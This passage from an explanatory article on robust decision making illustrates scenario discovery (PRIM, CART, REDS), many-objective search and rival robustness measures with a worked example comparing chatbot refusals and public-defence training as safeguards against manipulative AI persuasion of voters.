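The exercise produced a useful list of the conditions in which each safeguard would be too weak, and nobody had to say how likely any world was or forecast the reach of manipulative chatbots. But people chose the inputs, and some of the results depend heavily on those choices.

Refusals fail in 8 of the 27 worlds, but that doesn't give them a 30% chance of failing, because the fraction depends on which values the analyst put into the grid. Someone who is sure that reach will stay at 5% can ignore 18 of the worlds. In the other nine, having no safeguard fails three times, by 0.05 points, and either safeguard is enough on its own.

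The limit of 1 point was also a choice, and changing it can reverse the order of the two single safeguards. At a limit of 1.5 points, refusals fail in 7 worlds and public defence in 6. At 2 points, refusals again do better, with 5 failures to 6 for public defence. On a grid this coarse, a gap of one world is no reason to prefer refusals. Public defence also leaves the smaller shift in 18 of the 27 worlds, namely all those where displacement is 50% or more. A count of failures misses this because it depends only on whether a policy crosses the limit, not by how much. This is one reason analysts also score robustness in other ways.

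The combined policy's lead is much steadier. It has the fewest failures at all three limits, with 3 at a limit of 1.5 points and 2 at a limit of 2. But this result follows from how the example is built. Both multipliers are always below 1, so adding a safeguard can only reduce the shift. If warnings made people overconfident, or if refusals pushed manipulators toward a more persuasive model, both safeguards together might do worse than one alone, and more runs of this model would not show it.

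Leaving out persistence also affects the failure counts. If half of each change fades before election day, a 1-point limit on the lasting shift allows an initial shift of 2 points. Failures then drop from 15 to 9 with no safeguard and from 5 to 2 with the combined policy. Including the spread of beliefs from person to person would raise the counts again, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

### When safeguards have more than one goal

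The example scores policies only by the shift in opinion, so it includes no reason to stop adding safeguards. In practice, refusals also block some useful persuasion, and public training costs money. When there are several goals, usually no single policy is best for all of them.

Analysts can still discard the policies that are clearly inferior. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose, crudely, that each safeguard counts as one unit of burden on the public. With no safeguard, there are 15 failures and no burden. Refusals have 8 failures and a burden of 1, and the combined policy has 5 failures and a burden of 2. All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from one to another with fewer failures always adds burden. Public defence is not, because it has the same burden as refusals and one more failure.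 If a warning is only half as burdensome as a refusal, public defence becomes Pareto-optimal too. Somebody still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies by deciding how much burden is worth accepting to avoid a failure.

Real safeguards also come in degrees. A developer can set how readily a model refuses, how long its replies may be and how often it shows a warning, and these settings have far too many combinations to list by hand. Standard RDM offers little help here because it starts from policies that someone has already specified (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018). *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change* (Kasprzyk, Nataraj and colleagues, 2013) introduced many-objective robust decision making (MORDM), which adds an automatic search for candidate policies.

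The search uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generates a batch of policies, scores them on every goal, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. After many rounds, it produces a varied set of policies that are close to Pareto-optimal. To save computing time, MORDM runs this search in a single reference world, which represents the analysts' baseline assumptions. The analysts then test the resulting policies in a large sample of other worlds.

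That shortcut brings back some of the dependence on a forecast that RDM was meant to remove. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) measured how much this matters. Its test case was the lake problem, a standard exercise in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. More pollution benefits local industry and farming, but beyond a critical level the lake deteriorates and can't recover without intervention. The town has four goals: low peak pollution, a high chance of staying below the critical level, economic benefit, and few abrupt changes from year to year. Five quantities are deeply uncertain, including how quickly the lake clears itself.

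Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared MORDM with two alternatives. One repeats the search in each of several worlds, chosen because the first batch of policies did badly in them. The other looks for policies that do well across a sample of 50 worlds at once. They tested all the policies in the same 10,000 worlds, drawn by Latin hypercube sampling. They scored each policy on each goal by the share of worlds in which it met a set standard. Then they pooled the policies from all three methods and counted how many from each were still Pareto-optimal on those scores. They did this for three kinds of policy: a fixed schedule of pollution, a rule the town applies once a decade, and a rule it applies every year.

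| Where the search took place | Fixed schedule | Rule applied each decade | Rule applied each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference world (MORDM) | 1 of 90 | 2 of 48 | 6 of 110 |
| Five worlds, one at a time | 25 of 291 | 26 of 113 | 58 of 209 |
| 50 worlds at once | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 22 of 22 |

Almost none of the policies from the single reference world stayed in the pooled set, probably in part because that world was a favorable one. Its lake loses 42% of its pollution each year, close to the top of the range of 10% to 45%. A search for AI safeguards would run the same risk if its reference world used today's low reply rates to campaign texts, because the resulting policies would be finely tuned to a world in which few people talk to manipulative chatbots.

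In the reference world, though, the more robust policies from the 50-world search did much worse as a group than those from MORDM. For fixed schedules, they scored 0.053 against MORDM's 0.283 on a scale that rewards a set of policies for doing well on all the goals and for offering a wide choice of trade-offs. Searching in five worlds one at a time gave a score of 0.268, and Bartholomew and Kwakkel regard it as a pragmatic compromise. The lake is a simple test case, so these particular numbers may not carry over to other problems.

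Even the 50-world search depended on which worlds were sampled. For the rule that the town applies once a decade, it produced policies that polluted more heavily than those from the five-world search and kept the lake below its critical level in fewer of the 10,000 worlds. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the likely cause is that the 50 worlds happened to make heavy use of the lake look safer than it was. The five-world search avoided this because they had deliberately picked difficult worlds for it. Doing the same for AI safeguards would mean including worlds with high reach and high displacement in the search from the start, even if most experts think those worlds are unlikely.

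## How does scenario discovery find the conditions in which a safeguard fails?

Refusals and public defence together fail in only five worlds, so an analyst can find the pattern by eye. In four of them, manipulative conversations have their largest effect (21 points) and reach at least 20% of adults, and at least half of the blocked manipulators switch to another model. In the fifth, the effect is only 7 points, but the share of adults reached and the share of blocked manipulators who switch are both at their highest.

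A study with thousands of runs and twenty uncertainties needs an algorithm to find the conditions in which a safeguard fails. Most analysts use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999) introduced it to find the regions of a dataset where some quantity is unusually high. RAND researchers, including Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, adapted it to policy failures. Analysts label each run as a failure or a success, and PRIM looks for simple limits on the uncertainties to separate the failures from the successes.

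### Cutting away the safe worlds

PRIM starts with a "box" that contains every world. It considers cutting a slice from either end of each uncertainty's range, makes the cut that most raises the share of failures among the remaining worlds, and repeats. Analysts judge the resulting boxes by two fractions:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures

density = failures in the box / all worlds in the box

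They also want a box that people can understand. The usual proxy for interpretability is the number of uncertainties the box restricts, and fewer is better.

Refusals alone fail in 8 of the 27 worlds, so the initial density is 30%. If PRIM drops the worlds with an effect of 1 point, 18 worlds remain with all 8 failures, and density rises to 44%. Dropping a reach of 5% would do equally well. Dropping a displacement of 10% would raise density only to 39%, and dropping the highest value of any uncertainty would lower it. The next cuts follow in the same way:

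| Worlds removed | Worlds left | Failures left | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 8 | 100% | 30% |
| Effect of 1 point | 18 | 8 | 100% | 44% |
| Reach of 5% | 12 | 8 | 100% | 67% |
| Displacement of 10% | 8 | 7 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Displacement of 50% | 4 | 4 | 50% | 100% |

The cuts to effect and reach exclude no failures, because refusals never fail at the values removed. Removing a displacement of 10% excludes one failure, the world where reach and effect are so high that refusals are too weak even though few manipulators switch. The last cut excludes three failures to remove a single success.

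PRIM produces the whole series of boxes, known as the peeling trajectory, and leaves the choice among them to the analyst. Lempert (2020) presents this choice as a point where human insight joins the statistics. A regulator who must not miss a failure would take the box with 12 worlds. The box with 8 worlds is a reasonable compromise, and a policymaker could use it as a rule against relying on refusals alone when manipulative conversations reach at least a fifth of adults, those conversations move their opinions by at least 7 points, and at least half of the blocked manipulators switch to another model.

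For the combined policy, PRIM finds the pattern visible by eye. The limits on reach and displacement are the same, but the limit on effect is 21 points instead of 7. Public defence therefore mostly adds protection against conversations of moderate strength.

The advice about refusals is less reliable than it sounds, because the grid has no values of reach between 5% and 20%. At a reach of 6%, an effect of 21 points and a displacement of 90%, refusals would leave a shift of 1.15 points and fail. A regulator who relied on the "fifth of adults" would wrongly expect refusals to work in that case. Sampling many values of reach would locate the edge of the box more accurately.

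Another weakness of such a small grid is that it can produce ties. PRIM's last cut could instead have removed the worlds with a reach of 20% or those with an effect of 7 points, and either cut would also have left four worlds, all failures. The three possible boxes have identical scores, but the regulator would watch for something different depending on which one PRIM chose. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to widely used software for these methods, notes that programs break ties differently, though this made only small numerical differences on the guide's dataset.

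### Why the slices should be thin

Every cut in the example removed at least a third of the remaining worlds. PRIM normally removes about 5% at a time, so it would need about 24 cuts to shrink the box as much as the first three cuts did here. The P in PRIM stands for "patient" because the cuts are so small. A poor early cut loses little, and later cuts can make up for it. After cutting, PRIM can also paste thin slices back on if they improve the box.

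Thin slices are impossible when an uncertainty has only a few values. If a model of persuasion includes two rival theories of how beliefs spread, PRIM can only drop a whole theory, and half the worlds with it. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, show that such uncertainties can dominate the search, because a large cut often produces a large jump in density. They recommend dividing the jump by its cost:

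score of a cut = (density after − density before) / number of worlds removed

They tried this on a model of the European energy system with 46 uncertainties, some continuous and some with only a few categories. Over 20,000 runs, the new score led to boxes with better coverage and density than the old one. It made almost no difference on the data from Bryant and Lempert's original study of when an American renewable energy target would become too expensive. All nine uncertainties in that study were continuous. A study of AI influence that treats rival theories as an uncertainty would be more like the European case.

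### Decision trees

The main alternative to PRIM is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which splits the worlds into two groups at one value of one uncertainty. It chooses the split that brings each group as close as possible to all failures or all successes, then splits each group again.

In the worked example, CART's first three splits can match PRIM's first three cuts, but CART then goes on splitting the worlds that PRIM discards. If CART ran to the end, it would describe the 8 failures with perfect coverage and density. But it would need four separate boxes, two of them containing a single world each, and few policymakers could make much use of that description.

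ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, compared the algorithms on artificial data, where they knew the true shape of the failure region. Each shape had 10,000 points and a deliberately blurred edge.

| Shape of the failure region | PRIM | CART |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle turned by 45 degrees | 1 box, coverage 79%, density 80% | 3 boxes, coverage 70%, density 86% |
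| Barbell (two discs joined by a bar) | 2 boxes, coverage 68%, density 93% | 4 boxes, coverage 77%, density 90% |

Neither algorithm does better on both coverage and density, but CART always needs more boxes and gives the analyst one fixed result, while PRIM gives a series. For these reasons, ter Horst and colleagues prefer PRIM. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen prefer to use both and combine the findings, which takes little extra work once the simulation runs exist. CART can also handle more than two kinds of outcome at once, such as no, moderate and severe harm.

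### Chance findings

An algorithm that tries many cuts will find some that work only by luck. Suppose 9 of 100 worlds are failures and one of the uncertainties, say the average age of chatbot users, has no effect on the result. There is a 63% chance that none of the 9 failures falls in the lowest 5% of ages. If none does, cutting off that slice would slightly raise the density of failures, and the final box might include an irrelevant condition on age.

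Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, measured how often this happens. In 19 test problems where some inputs had no effect, PRIM restricted an average of 2.8 irrelevant inputs with 400 runs and 2.2 with 1,600. They also drew pairs of samples from the same problem and compared the resulting boxes. With 400 runs, the two boxes shared on average only 43% of the volume they jointly covered. An analyst with a different sample might therefore have given a regulator noticeably different advice.

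Their remedy, later named REDS, is to train a second model on the simulation runs. They used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to predict whether a world is a failure. The forest then labels 100,000 new worlds, and PRIM searches those instead of the original few hundred. One variant of the method restricted only 0.1 irrelevant inputs on average. Across 33 test problems, REDS with 400 runs did about as well as PRIM with 1,600, which is 75% fewer. The version of the paper published in 2021, *REDS*, gives the average reduction in runs as 50% to 75%, depending on the measure of quality. Philippe Cudré-Mauroux of the University of Fribourg re-ran their code and reproduced all the results.

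REDS is most useful when each simulation run is slow, but it can't add information that the runs lack. If the forest mispredicts outcomes in a region where failures are rare, the box will be wrong there too.

Simpler protections include the significance test that Bryant and Lempert added to PRIM, which flags conditions that could easily have arisen by chance. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, run PRIM many times on random resamples of the data, partly because a search that always takes the best next cut can get stuck on a mediocre box. Torres Lahoz, Lima Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, add simulation runs where they help most, inside the current box and along its edges. They also cite a rule of thumb that *n*^(1/*k*) should be at least 1.5 to 3 for an initial sample of *n* runs with *k* uncertainties.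 With twenty uncertainties, even 1.5 requires about 3,300 runs.

### Correlated inputs and awkward shapes

PRIM can also attribute failures to the wrong uncertainty. Latin hypercube sampling varies each uncertainty independently, but analysts sometimes leave out combinations they consider implausible. If they include highly persuasive chatbots only in worlds where many people use chatbots, persuasiveness and use rise together. PRIM can then restrict the range of either one with nearly the same result, whichever causes the failures.

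The best protection is to sample inputs independently wherever possible. For data that can't be sampled this way, such as genetic data, Dazard and Rao developed a method in *PRIM-RPCA* that combines PRIM and CART with a step that reduces the number of dimensions. Analysts can also bundle related inputs from the start. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe a study of the world economy by Rozenberg and colleagues that sorted its inputs into four groups, including globalization and equity, and varied each group as a unit. From the resulting box, analysts can identify only the group that matters, but they avoid singling out one of its inputs without evidence.

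Another problem is that failure regions are seldom shaped like boxes. In the worked example, refusals fail wherever reach × effect × multiplier exceeds 1, and the region's boundary is curved. A very high reach can cause a failure even when displacement is low, so the chosen box misses one failure.

One solution is to add a second box containing the worlds with a reach of 40% and an effect of 21 points. Coverage then rises to 100%, and the safeguard fails in 8 of the 9 worlds in the two boxes. But each extra box makes the result harder to explain, and ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four.

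Analysts can also rotate the data using principal component analysis before running PRIM. This suits failure regions with straight, slanted edges, but it produces conditions that are weighted sums of different kinds of quantities, such as 0.6 times reach plus 0.4 times displacement. ter Horst and colleagues also tested a kind of decision tree that can make slanted cuts. On the turned rectangle, it reached 80% coverage and 84% density, hardly better than PRIM's single box, and its rules were much more complicated.

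In the worked example, a better choice of input helps more than either. The analyst can replace reach and effect with their product, which is the shift that would occur without a safeguard. A box with a shift of at least 2.8 points and a displacement of at least 50% contains six worlds, all of them failures. This box has a coverage of 75%, compared with 50% for the best earlier box with a density of 100%, and it restricts two quantities instead of three. The drawback is that nobody can directly observe how far opinion would have moved without a safeguard that is already in place, whereas a regulator can survey people about their use of chatbots.

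### Agent-based models

The description so far assumes that a safeguard either always fails or never fails in a given world. In an agent-based model, agents often meet at random, so the safeguard can fail in one run of a world and hold in another. The failure region then has a blurred edge, where some runs fail and others succeed.

The usual response is to run each world many times and take the average. Greeven, Kraan and colleagues did this in *The Emergence of Climate Change Mitigation Action by Society* (2016), using a model of five governments, each with 100 citizens, over the twenty-first century. Citizens become more or less worried about the climate and vote accordingly, while governments negotiate with one another and impose what they agree on. Greeven and colleagues drew 1,000 worlds by Latin hypercube sampling and ran each 100 times. The 100,000 runs took about three and a half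 hours on one workstation.

They then used PRIM to find the conditions under which emissions would fall by more than 35% overall by 2100. These were that the climate and the economy are highly sensitive to emissions, disasters prompt people to cut emissions, and governments negotiate cooperatively. The last two conditions concern the form of the model. Researchers disagree about whether disasters make people favor cutting emissions or adapting to the damage, and about which branch of game theory describes climate talks. The model could switch between these alternatives, which allowed the analysis to find two conditions it would have missed by varying only the numbers in a single version.

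Greeven and colleagues turned their results into two short narratives, one of strong climate action and one of weak action. They concede that neither is particularly surprising, but the exercise reduced 15 uncertain factors to a handful that mattered, including how far ahead people and governments look.

Averaging repeated runs is harder to defend. Sher (2024), in *Reading Between the Boxes*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied scenario discovery to an agent-based model of households and firms adapting to climate change in a coastal economy. Sher looked for tipping points, where a small change in conditions sends the population down a different path, and found some possible ones, but calls the work very preliminary. Sher also concludes that simple averaging is unfit for models this complex, because it can erase distinct kinds of behavior.

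This could be a serious problem for a model of persuasion. Suppose that in 90 of 100 runs of a world a false belief dies out after shifting opinion by 0.2 points, and that in the other 10 it spreads and shifts opinion by 8 points. The average shift is 0.98 points, so the world stays within a 1-point limit even though 10 runs far exceed it. An analyst could instead label the world a failure if more than, for example, 5% of its runs exceed the limit. PRIM then works as before, but someone has to choose the 5% threshold.

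Sher also regrets varying inputs that policymakers can't control. For a persuasion safeguard, being able to measure the inputs would matter at least as much, especially if a regulator later wants to set a limit at the edge of a box.

### Outcomes that change over time

A single pass-or-fail label also leaves out timing. A 3-point shift in opinion caused by manipulation just before an election may do more damage than a lasting 1-point shift, even if it fades afterward. But a test of opinion at the end of the year would detect only the lasting shift.

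In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) group runs by their whole course instead. Their model of a fictional protest movement tracks total numbers of potential, new, experienced and retired protesters rather than individual agents, and it involves no chance. They ran it in 1,000 worlds, recorded the number of protests and of experienced protesters over time, and used an algorithm to sort the runs into five groups with similar curves. In one group, for example, protest flares up, nearly dies out and then returns. They kept the four most influential of the 20 inputs and used PRIM to find a box for each group.

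The boxes' coverage ranged from 30% to 67%, and 321 of the 1,000 worlds fell in no box. Steinmann and colleagues had aimed for a density of 80%. Three boxes reached it and a fourth came close, but the fifth, for movements that stay highly active, had a density of only 27%, so most of the worlds inside it belonged to other groups.

They checked the boxes by drawing new worlds from inside each one, running the model again, and comparing the new curves with the old ones by eye. They judged the curves similar in all five groups, but that is hard to accept as confirmation for the box with a density of 27%. Counting how many of the new runs belonged to the right group would have been a stricter test, and it would be just as easy to use on a box that describes when a safeguard fails.

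## What counts as robust, and is it a good reason to choose a safeguard?

A regulator that knows where each safeguard fails still has to choose between them. In the worked example, refusals and public defence work best together, but the budget or users' patience may allow only one. Refusals keep the shift in opinion within the 1-point limit in 19 of the 27 worlds and public defence does so in 18, so refusals look slightly more robust. Public defence is better by most other measures of robustness.

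### Five measures and their results

In the formulas below, *L(q, w)* is the shift in opinion that remains under policy *q* in world *w*, and *n* is the number of worlds. Lower is better for the first three scores, and higher is better for the last two.

| Measure | Formula | Refusals | Public defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Wald) | the largest *L(q, w)* in any world | 7.6 points | 4.2 points |
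| Equal-weight average (Laplace) | the sum of *L(q, w)* over all worlds, divided by *n* | 1.15 points | 1.05 points |
| Greatest regret (Savage) | the largest value of *L(q, w)* − *L(q\*, w)*, where *q\** is the best available policy in *w* | 3.4 points | 2.6 points |
| Share of worlds meeting a standard | the number of worlds where *L(q, w)* ≤ 1, divided by *n* | 19 of 27 | 18 of 27 |
| Info-gap radius | the largest α for which *L(q, u)* ≤ 1 at every value *u* within α of the best guess | 2.1 points | 3 points |

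Refusals do badly in the worst case because they stop only 9% of the influence when displacement is 90%, while public defence always stops half. The share of worlds barely reflects this difference.

The worst case has its own weakness because it depends on a single world. If the regulator disregards each policy's two worst results and compares the third-worst, refusals do better, at 3.8 points to 4.2. Some analysts compromise in this way. Helgeson describes a study by Quinn and colleagues that judged each way of running reservoirs on Vietnam's Red River by its tenth-worst result in 1,000 simulations.

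An option's average outcome can be far better than its worst case. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, imagines a stranger who leaves some envelopes on a doorstep and lets the householder open one. One envelope holds either $201 or $202. Another holds $2, $10,234 or $4 million, and nobody knows how likely each amount is. A householder who follows Wald's rule compares only the worst cases and picks the first envelope. One who follows Laplace's rule treats the amounts as equally likely and picks the second, which is worth more than $1.3 million on average.

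Robustness measures often disagree less on real planning problems. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared measures on three cases: water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como, and flood protection on an invented Dutch river. For each pair of plans, they checked whether two measures ranked the same plan higher. Across the five objectives in these cases, the greatest regret and the average agreed on 89% to 100% of pairs. The worst case and the average agreed on at least 90% of pairs for four objectives, but on only 41% for Adelaide's water supply. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, so the worst-case measure scored them the same.

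McPhail and colleagues explain that if one option beats another in every scenario, their ranking doesn't depend on the measure of robustness, and that measures are more likely to disagree when the better option changes from scenario to scenario. The better of the two safeguards here does change, because refusals are better when few blocked manipulators switch to another model and public defence is better when many do.

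They also suggest matching the measure to the decision. A pass-or-fail measure suits a city that must not run out of water, and regret suits a planner who worries about paying for capacity that nobody needs. A 1-point shift in opinion is only sometimes a hard limit. It might decide a close election, but for belief in a false health claim, a shift of 1.1 points is little worse than one of 0.9. There, the size of the shift matters more than the number of failures, which favors public defence on this grid. *How robust is a robust policy*, a study of European energy policy, uses five measures and recommends always using several.

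### How far can a best guess be wrong?

The info-gap radius starts from one best guess instead of a list of worlds. Suppose the regulator guesses that manipulative conversations reach 20% of adults and move their opinions by 7 points, and that half of the blocked manipulators switch to another model. It is unsure only about the 7 points. Under refusals, the shift is 0.2 × 0.55 × the effect, which stays within 1 point until the effect reaches 9.1 points. Under public defence, the shift is 0.2 × 0.5 × the effect, and the limit is 10 points. The radius is the distance from the guess to the limit, which is 2.1 points for refusals and 3 for public defence, so public defence is more robust by this measure.

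Sniedovich objects that this calculation ignores the size of the full range of uncertainty. The two radii would be the same whether the effect could rise to 12 points or to 100. In the worked example, the effect could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points, and the interval that determines public defence's score, from 4 to 10, covers less than a third of that range. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), Sniedovich calls such tests utterly unsuitable when the estimate is poor and the range vast, as is the case for AI influence.

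The result also depends on guesses that the calculation holds fixed. If the regulator had guessed a displacement of 40% instead of 50%, refusals would have remained acceptable until the effect reached 10.9 points, and they would have ranked first.

Ben-Haim (2010), the engineer who developed info-gap theory, replies that the test isn't local because it has no fixed boundary. The interval around the guess keeps expanding, usually without limit, and the analyst asks how wrong the guess can be before the policy stops giving acceptable results. Ben-Haim accepts that a different guess will usually lead to a different decision, but says this doesn't mean the analyst is assuming the guess is correct.

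In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, Sniedovich answers that the method measures only the size of the safe region around an estimate. This seems right, because the expansion stops at the first failure and nothing beyond that point affects the score. Suppose the estimated effect is 7 points, and a warning fails between 9 and 11 points but works above that because people heed it when manipulation is blatant. Its safe region has a radius of 2 points. A safeguard that fails at every effect above 10 points has a radius of 3 and would rank higher, although it is useless in the most dangerous cases.

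However, the radius is more informative when a policy only gets worse as the uncertain quantity rises. With reach and displacement fixed at the regulator's guesses, public defence meets the limit at every effect where refusals do, and also at effects between 9.1 and 10 points. It is therefore at least as likely to succeed as refusals, whatever the probability of each effect. Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems" that prove this link between robustness and the chance of success under particular conditions. Those conditions fail in the example once displacement can vary too, because each safeguard then succeeds in some worlds where the other fails.

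They also disagree about whether info-gap is a new theory. Sniedovich proves that it is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule. In the proof, the decision-maker chooses both a policy and a radius α. The payoff is α if the policy meets the standard everywhere within that radius and zero otherwise. The choice with the best worst-case payoff is the info-gap answer.

Ben-Haim agrees that the worst-case rule can always describe an info-gap choice after the fact, but points out that the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose reach is 20%, the effect is 7 points, and displacement is guessed at 30% but could be as high as 90%. The largest possible shift is 0.7 points under public defence and 1.3 under refusals, so the ordinary worst-case rule favours public defence. But if the regulator requires a shift of no more than 0.6 points, public defence fails even at the guessed displacement,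 while refusals meet the limit until displacement reaches about 37%, so info-gap favours refusals.

The proof and the example are compatible because Sniedovich's version of the worst-case rule lets the decision-maker choose the radius, whereas the ordinary version takes the range as given. For a regulator, the practical objection about distant possibilities matters much more than whether info-gap is new. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap out of their comparison because they thought local tests were unsuited to deep uncertainty. They also note that it widens the range of every uncertain quantity at the same rate. An analyst would therefore have to decide how many points of displacement equal one point of effect, which no experiment can determine.

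### Does counting worlds hide probabilities?

Finding that refusals succeed in 19 of 27 worlds didn't require anyone to say how likely each world was. But someone who thought all 27 worlds equally likely would get the same figure for the probability of success. This troubles Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) in *Tough enough*, a philosophical assessment of robust decision making. They trace the point to Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, who proposed a measure in 1972 that counts acceptable outcomes and noted that it is equivalent to Laplace's rule if an acceptable outcome is worth 1 and any other outcome 0.

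If the count contains hidden probabilities, changing the grid should change the result. The next table uses the same values of reach and effect but three different sets of values for displacement. Public defence doesn't depend on displacement, and its greatest regret occurs at 10% displacement, which is in every set, so its scores stay the same.

| Measure | Public defence | Refusals at 10%, 50%, 90% | Refusals at 10%, 20%, 90% | Refusals at 10%, 30%, 50% |
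|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds within the limit | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Average shift | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Worst case | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| Greatest regret | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.42 |

Changing only the middle value from 50% to 20% makes refusals the best option on average. It leaves the worst case and the greatest regret unchanged, because both occur at the top of the range. Lowering the top value to 50% nearly eliminates the regret of choosing refusals, though public defence still has the better worst case.

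Averages and counts therefore depend on how densely the analyst fills the range, while the other two measures depend on where the range ends. No one has measured displacement, so the analyst has little evidence for either choice.

Running more worlds doesn't solve this, because the result depends on which quantity the analyst samples evenly. If displacement is spread evenly from 10% to 90%, it averages 50%. The analyst could equally well describe the same range by the number of manipulators who switch for each one who gives up, which runs from 1/9 to 9. Spreading values evenly over that ratio gives an average displacement of about 75%. Both samples could contain a million worlds and look neutral, yet refusals would leave an average of 55% of the influence in the first and 78% in the second.

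Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a partial solution for robust decision making. Analysts can test a policy against many probability distributions instead of many worlds, and ask in what proportion of them its expected result is acceptable. This seems to require a judgment about how likely each distribution is to be the right one. If it does, then by an argument from the statistician Leonard Savage, someone who thinks the chance of 90% displacement is equally likely to be 20% or 80% ought to act as if it were 50%. Analysts would then end up with the kind of single probability they were trying to avoid.

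They reply that perhaps no single distribution is right. When evidence is vague, an ideally rational person might hold the whole set of distributions without thinking that one of them must be correct. Measuring how much of the set favors a policy would then not be a judgment of probability. But Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because writers on robust decision making often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

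They find the charge harder to answer when analysts count worlds, as most studies do, because exactly one world will turn out to be real. A count seems unable to justify choosing refusals without some view about which worlds are likely.

### Bringing probabilities in last

An analyst can instead wait until the end to introduce probabilities, and then ask only for those that would change the decision. Suppose displacement is either 10% or 90%, and *p* is the chance that it is 90%. Refusals leave 19% of the influence in one case and 91% in the other, while public defence always leaves 50%. Their expected results are equal when

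0.19(1 − *p*) + 0.91*p* = 0.5

which gives *p* = 0.31/0.72, or about 43%. If the chance of 90% displacement is higher than this break-even point, public defence has the lower expected shift. The regulator doesn't need an exact probability. An expert who says "at least 60%" and another who says "about 80%" disagree, but both should recommend public defence.

The same calculation works for more than two values of displacement, because the influence that remains after refusals rises linearly with displacement. Public defence is better whenever the expected displacement exceeds about 44%. If reach and effect are independent of displacement, their probabilities don't affect this comparison.

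There is a precedent in climate policy. Robalino and Lempert, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe, compared a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies. They mapped which policy was better given the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination did better when both probabilities were moderate or large. Readers could find their own estimates on the map and see which policy those estimates favored.

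The break-even point still depends on choices that the regulator has to examine:

| Assumption | Chance of 90% displacement above which public defence is better |
|---|---|
| Harm is proportional to the shift in opinion | 43% |
| Harm grows with the square of the shift | 27% |
| The influence before safeguards is three times as large in worlds with 90% displacement | 20% |
| Only failures of the 1-point limit matter, and all nine pairs of reach and effect are equally likely | 67% |

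An expert who puts the chance at 50% would choose public defence if the goal is to reduce the average shift, but refusals if the goal is to reduce the number of failures. A better probability from the expert wouldn't settle the choice, because the choice depends on what counts as harm.

Helgeson sees this late use of probabilities as part of a broader difference between robust decision making and traditional decision theory. Decision theorists mostly take the options and possible states of the world as given and study which option a rational person would choose. Analysts who use robust decision making put more of their effort into working out what the options and states are. Helgeson describes a planning example for Boston's reservoirs in which analysts first worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the system's reliability below 95%. Climate scientists then needed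 to estimate only the chance that the future would be too dry, and could leave out many details that didn't affect the decision.

A simple division of the worlds loses information, though. Scenario discovery put eight worlds in the box where refusals usually fail, but the shift under refusals in those worlds ranges from 0.8 to 7.6 points. The probability of ending up in the box is easier to estimate than the probability of each world, but the regulator can't infer from it how much harm to expect there.

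Helgeson also notes that such a division favors whichever policy the analysts started with, because they draw the lines around that policy's failures. The box for refusals depends on displacement, which doesn't affect public defence. Public defence fails in six of the eight worlds in the box and in three outside it, so the probability of the box alone can't show which safeguard is better. The usual reply is to repeat the analysis starting from each policy in turn. This helps, but Helgeson observes that it fits poorly with decision theory's assumption that deliberation should end in one definitive description of the problem. A regulator with two descriptions that favor different safeguards still has to decide which description matters more.

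### When experts disagree about the probability

Break-even analysis settles the choice only if all the credible probabilities fall on the same side of the break-even point. For example, it doesn't settle the choice if the break-even point is a 43% chance that displacement is 90%, and the evidence allows anything from 20% to 70%.

The philosopher John Broome would tell the regulator to make its best estimate and maximize expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad report that he concedes the evidence on climate change doesn't determine all the probabilities, but thinks expected value theory is so well founded that policymakers should do their best to apply it. A regulator whose best estimate was 40% would choose refusals, and one whose estimate was 50% would choose public defence.

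Mogensen and Thorstad identify the main worry about this advice as the possibility that the best policy under one estimate might be terrible under others that the evidence also allows. Philosophers have proposed several rules for working with a whole range of probabilities, and in the example those rules give different answers:

- One rule permits any policy that is best under at least one probability in the range. It permits both safeguards.
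- A stricter rule permits only a policy that is best under every probability in the range. It permits neither.
- A cautious rule judges each policy by its lowest expected value. It picks public defence, because refusals would leave 69% of the influence if the chance were 70%.

Mogensen and Thorstad object that all three rules give too much power to individual probabilities, since a single one can permit a policy, rule it out or determine its score. They find it more natural to judge a policy by the share of the probability range over which it performs acceptably. If the regulator wants to stop at least 40% of the influence in expectation, public defence meets that target across the whole range, and refusals meet it across only about three-quarters. This test gives a clear answer, but it gives equal weight to equal parts of the range, so it is again open to the objection that it relies on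 hidden probabilities.

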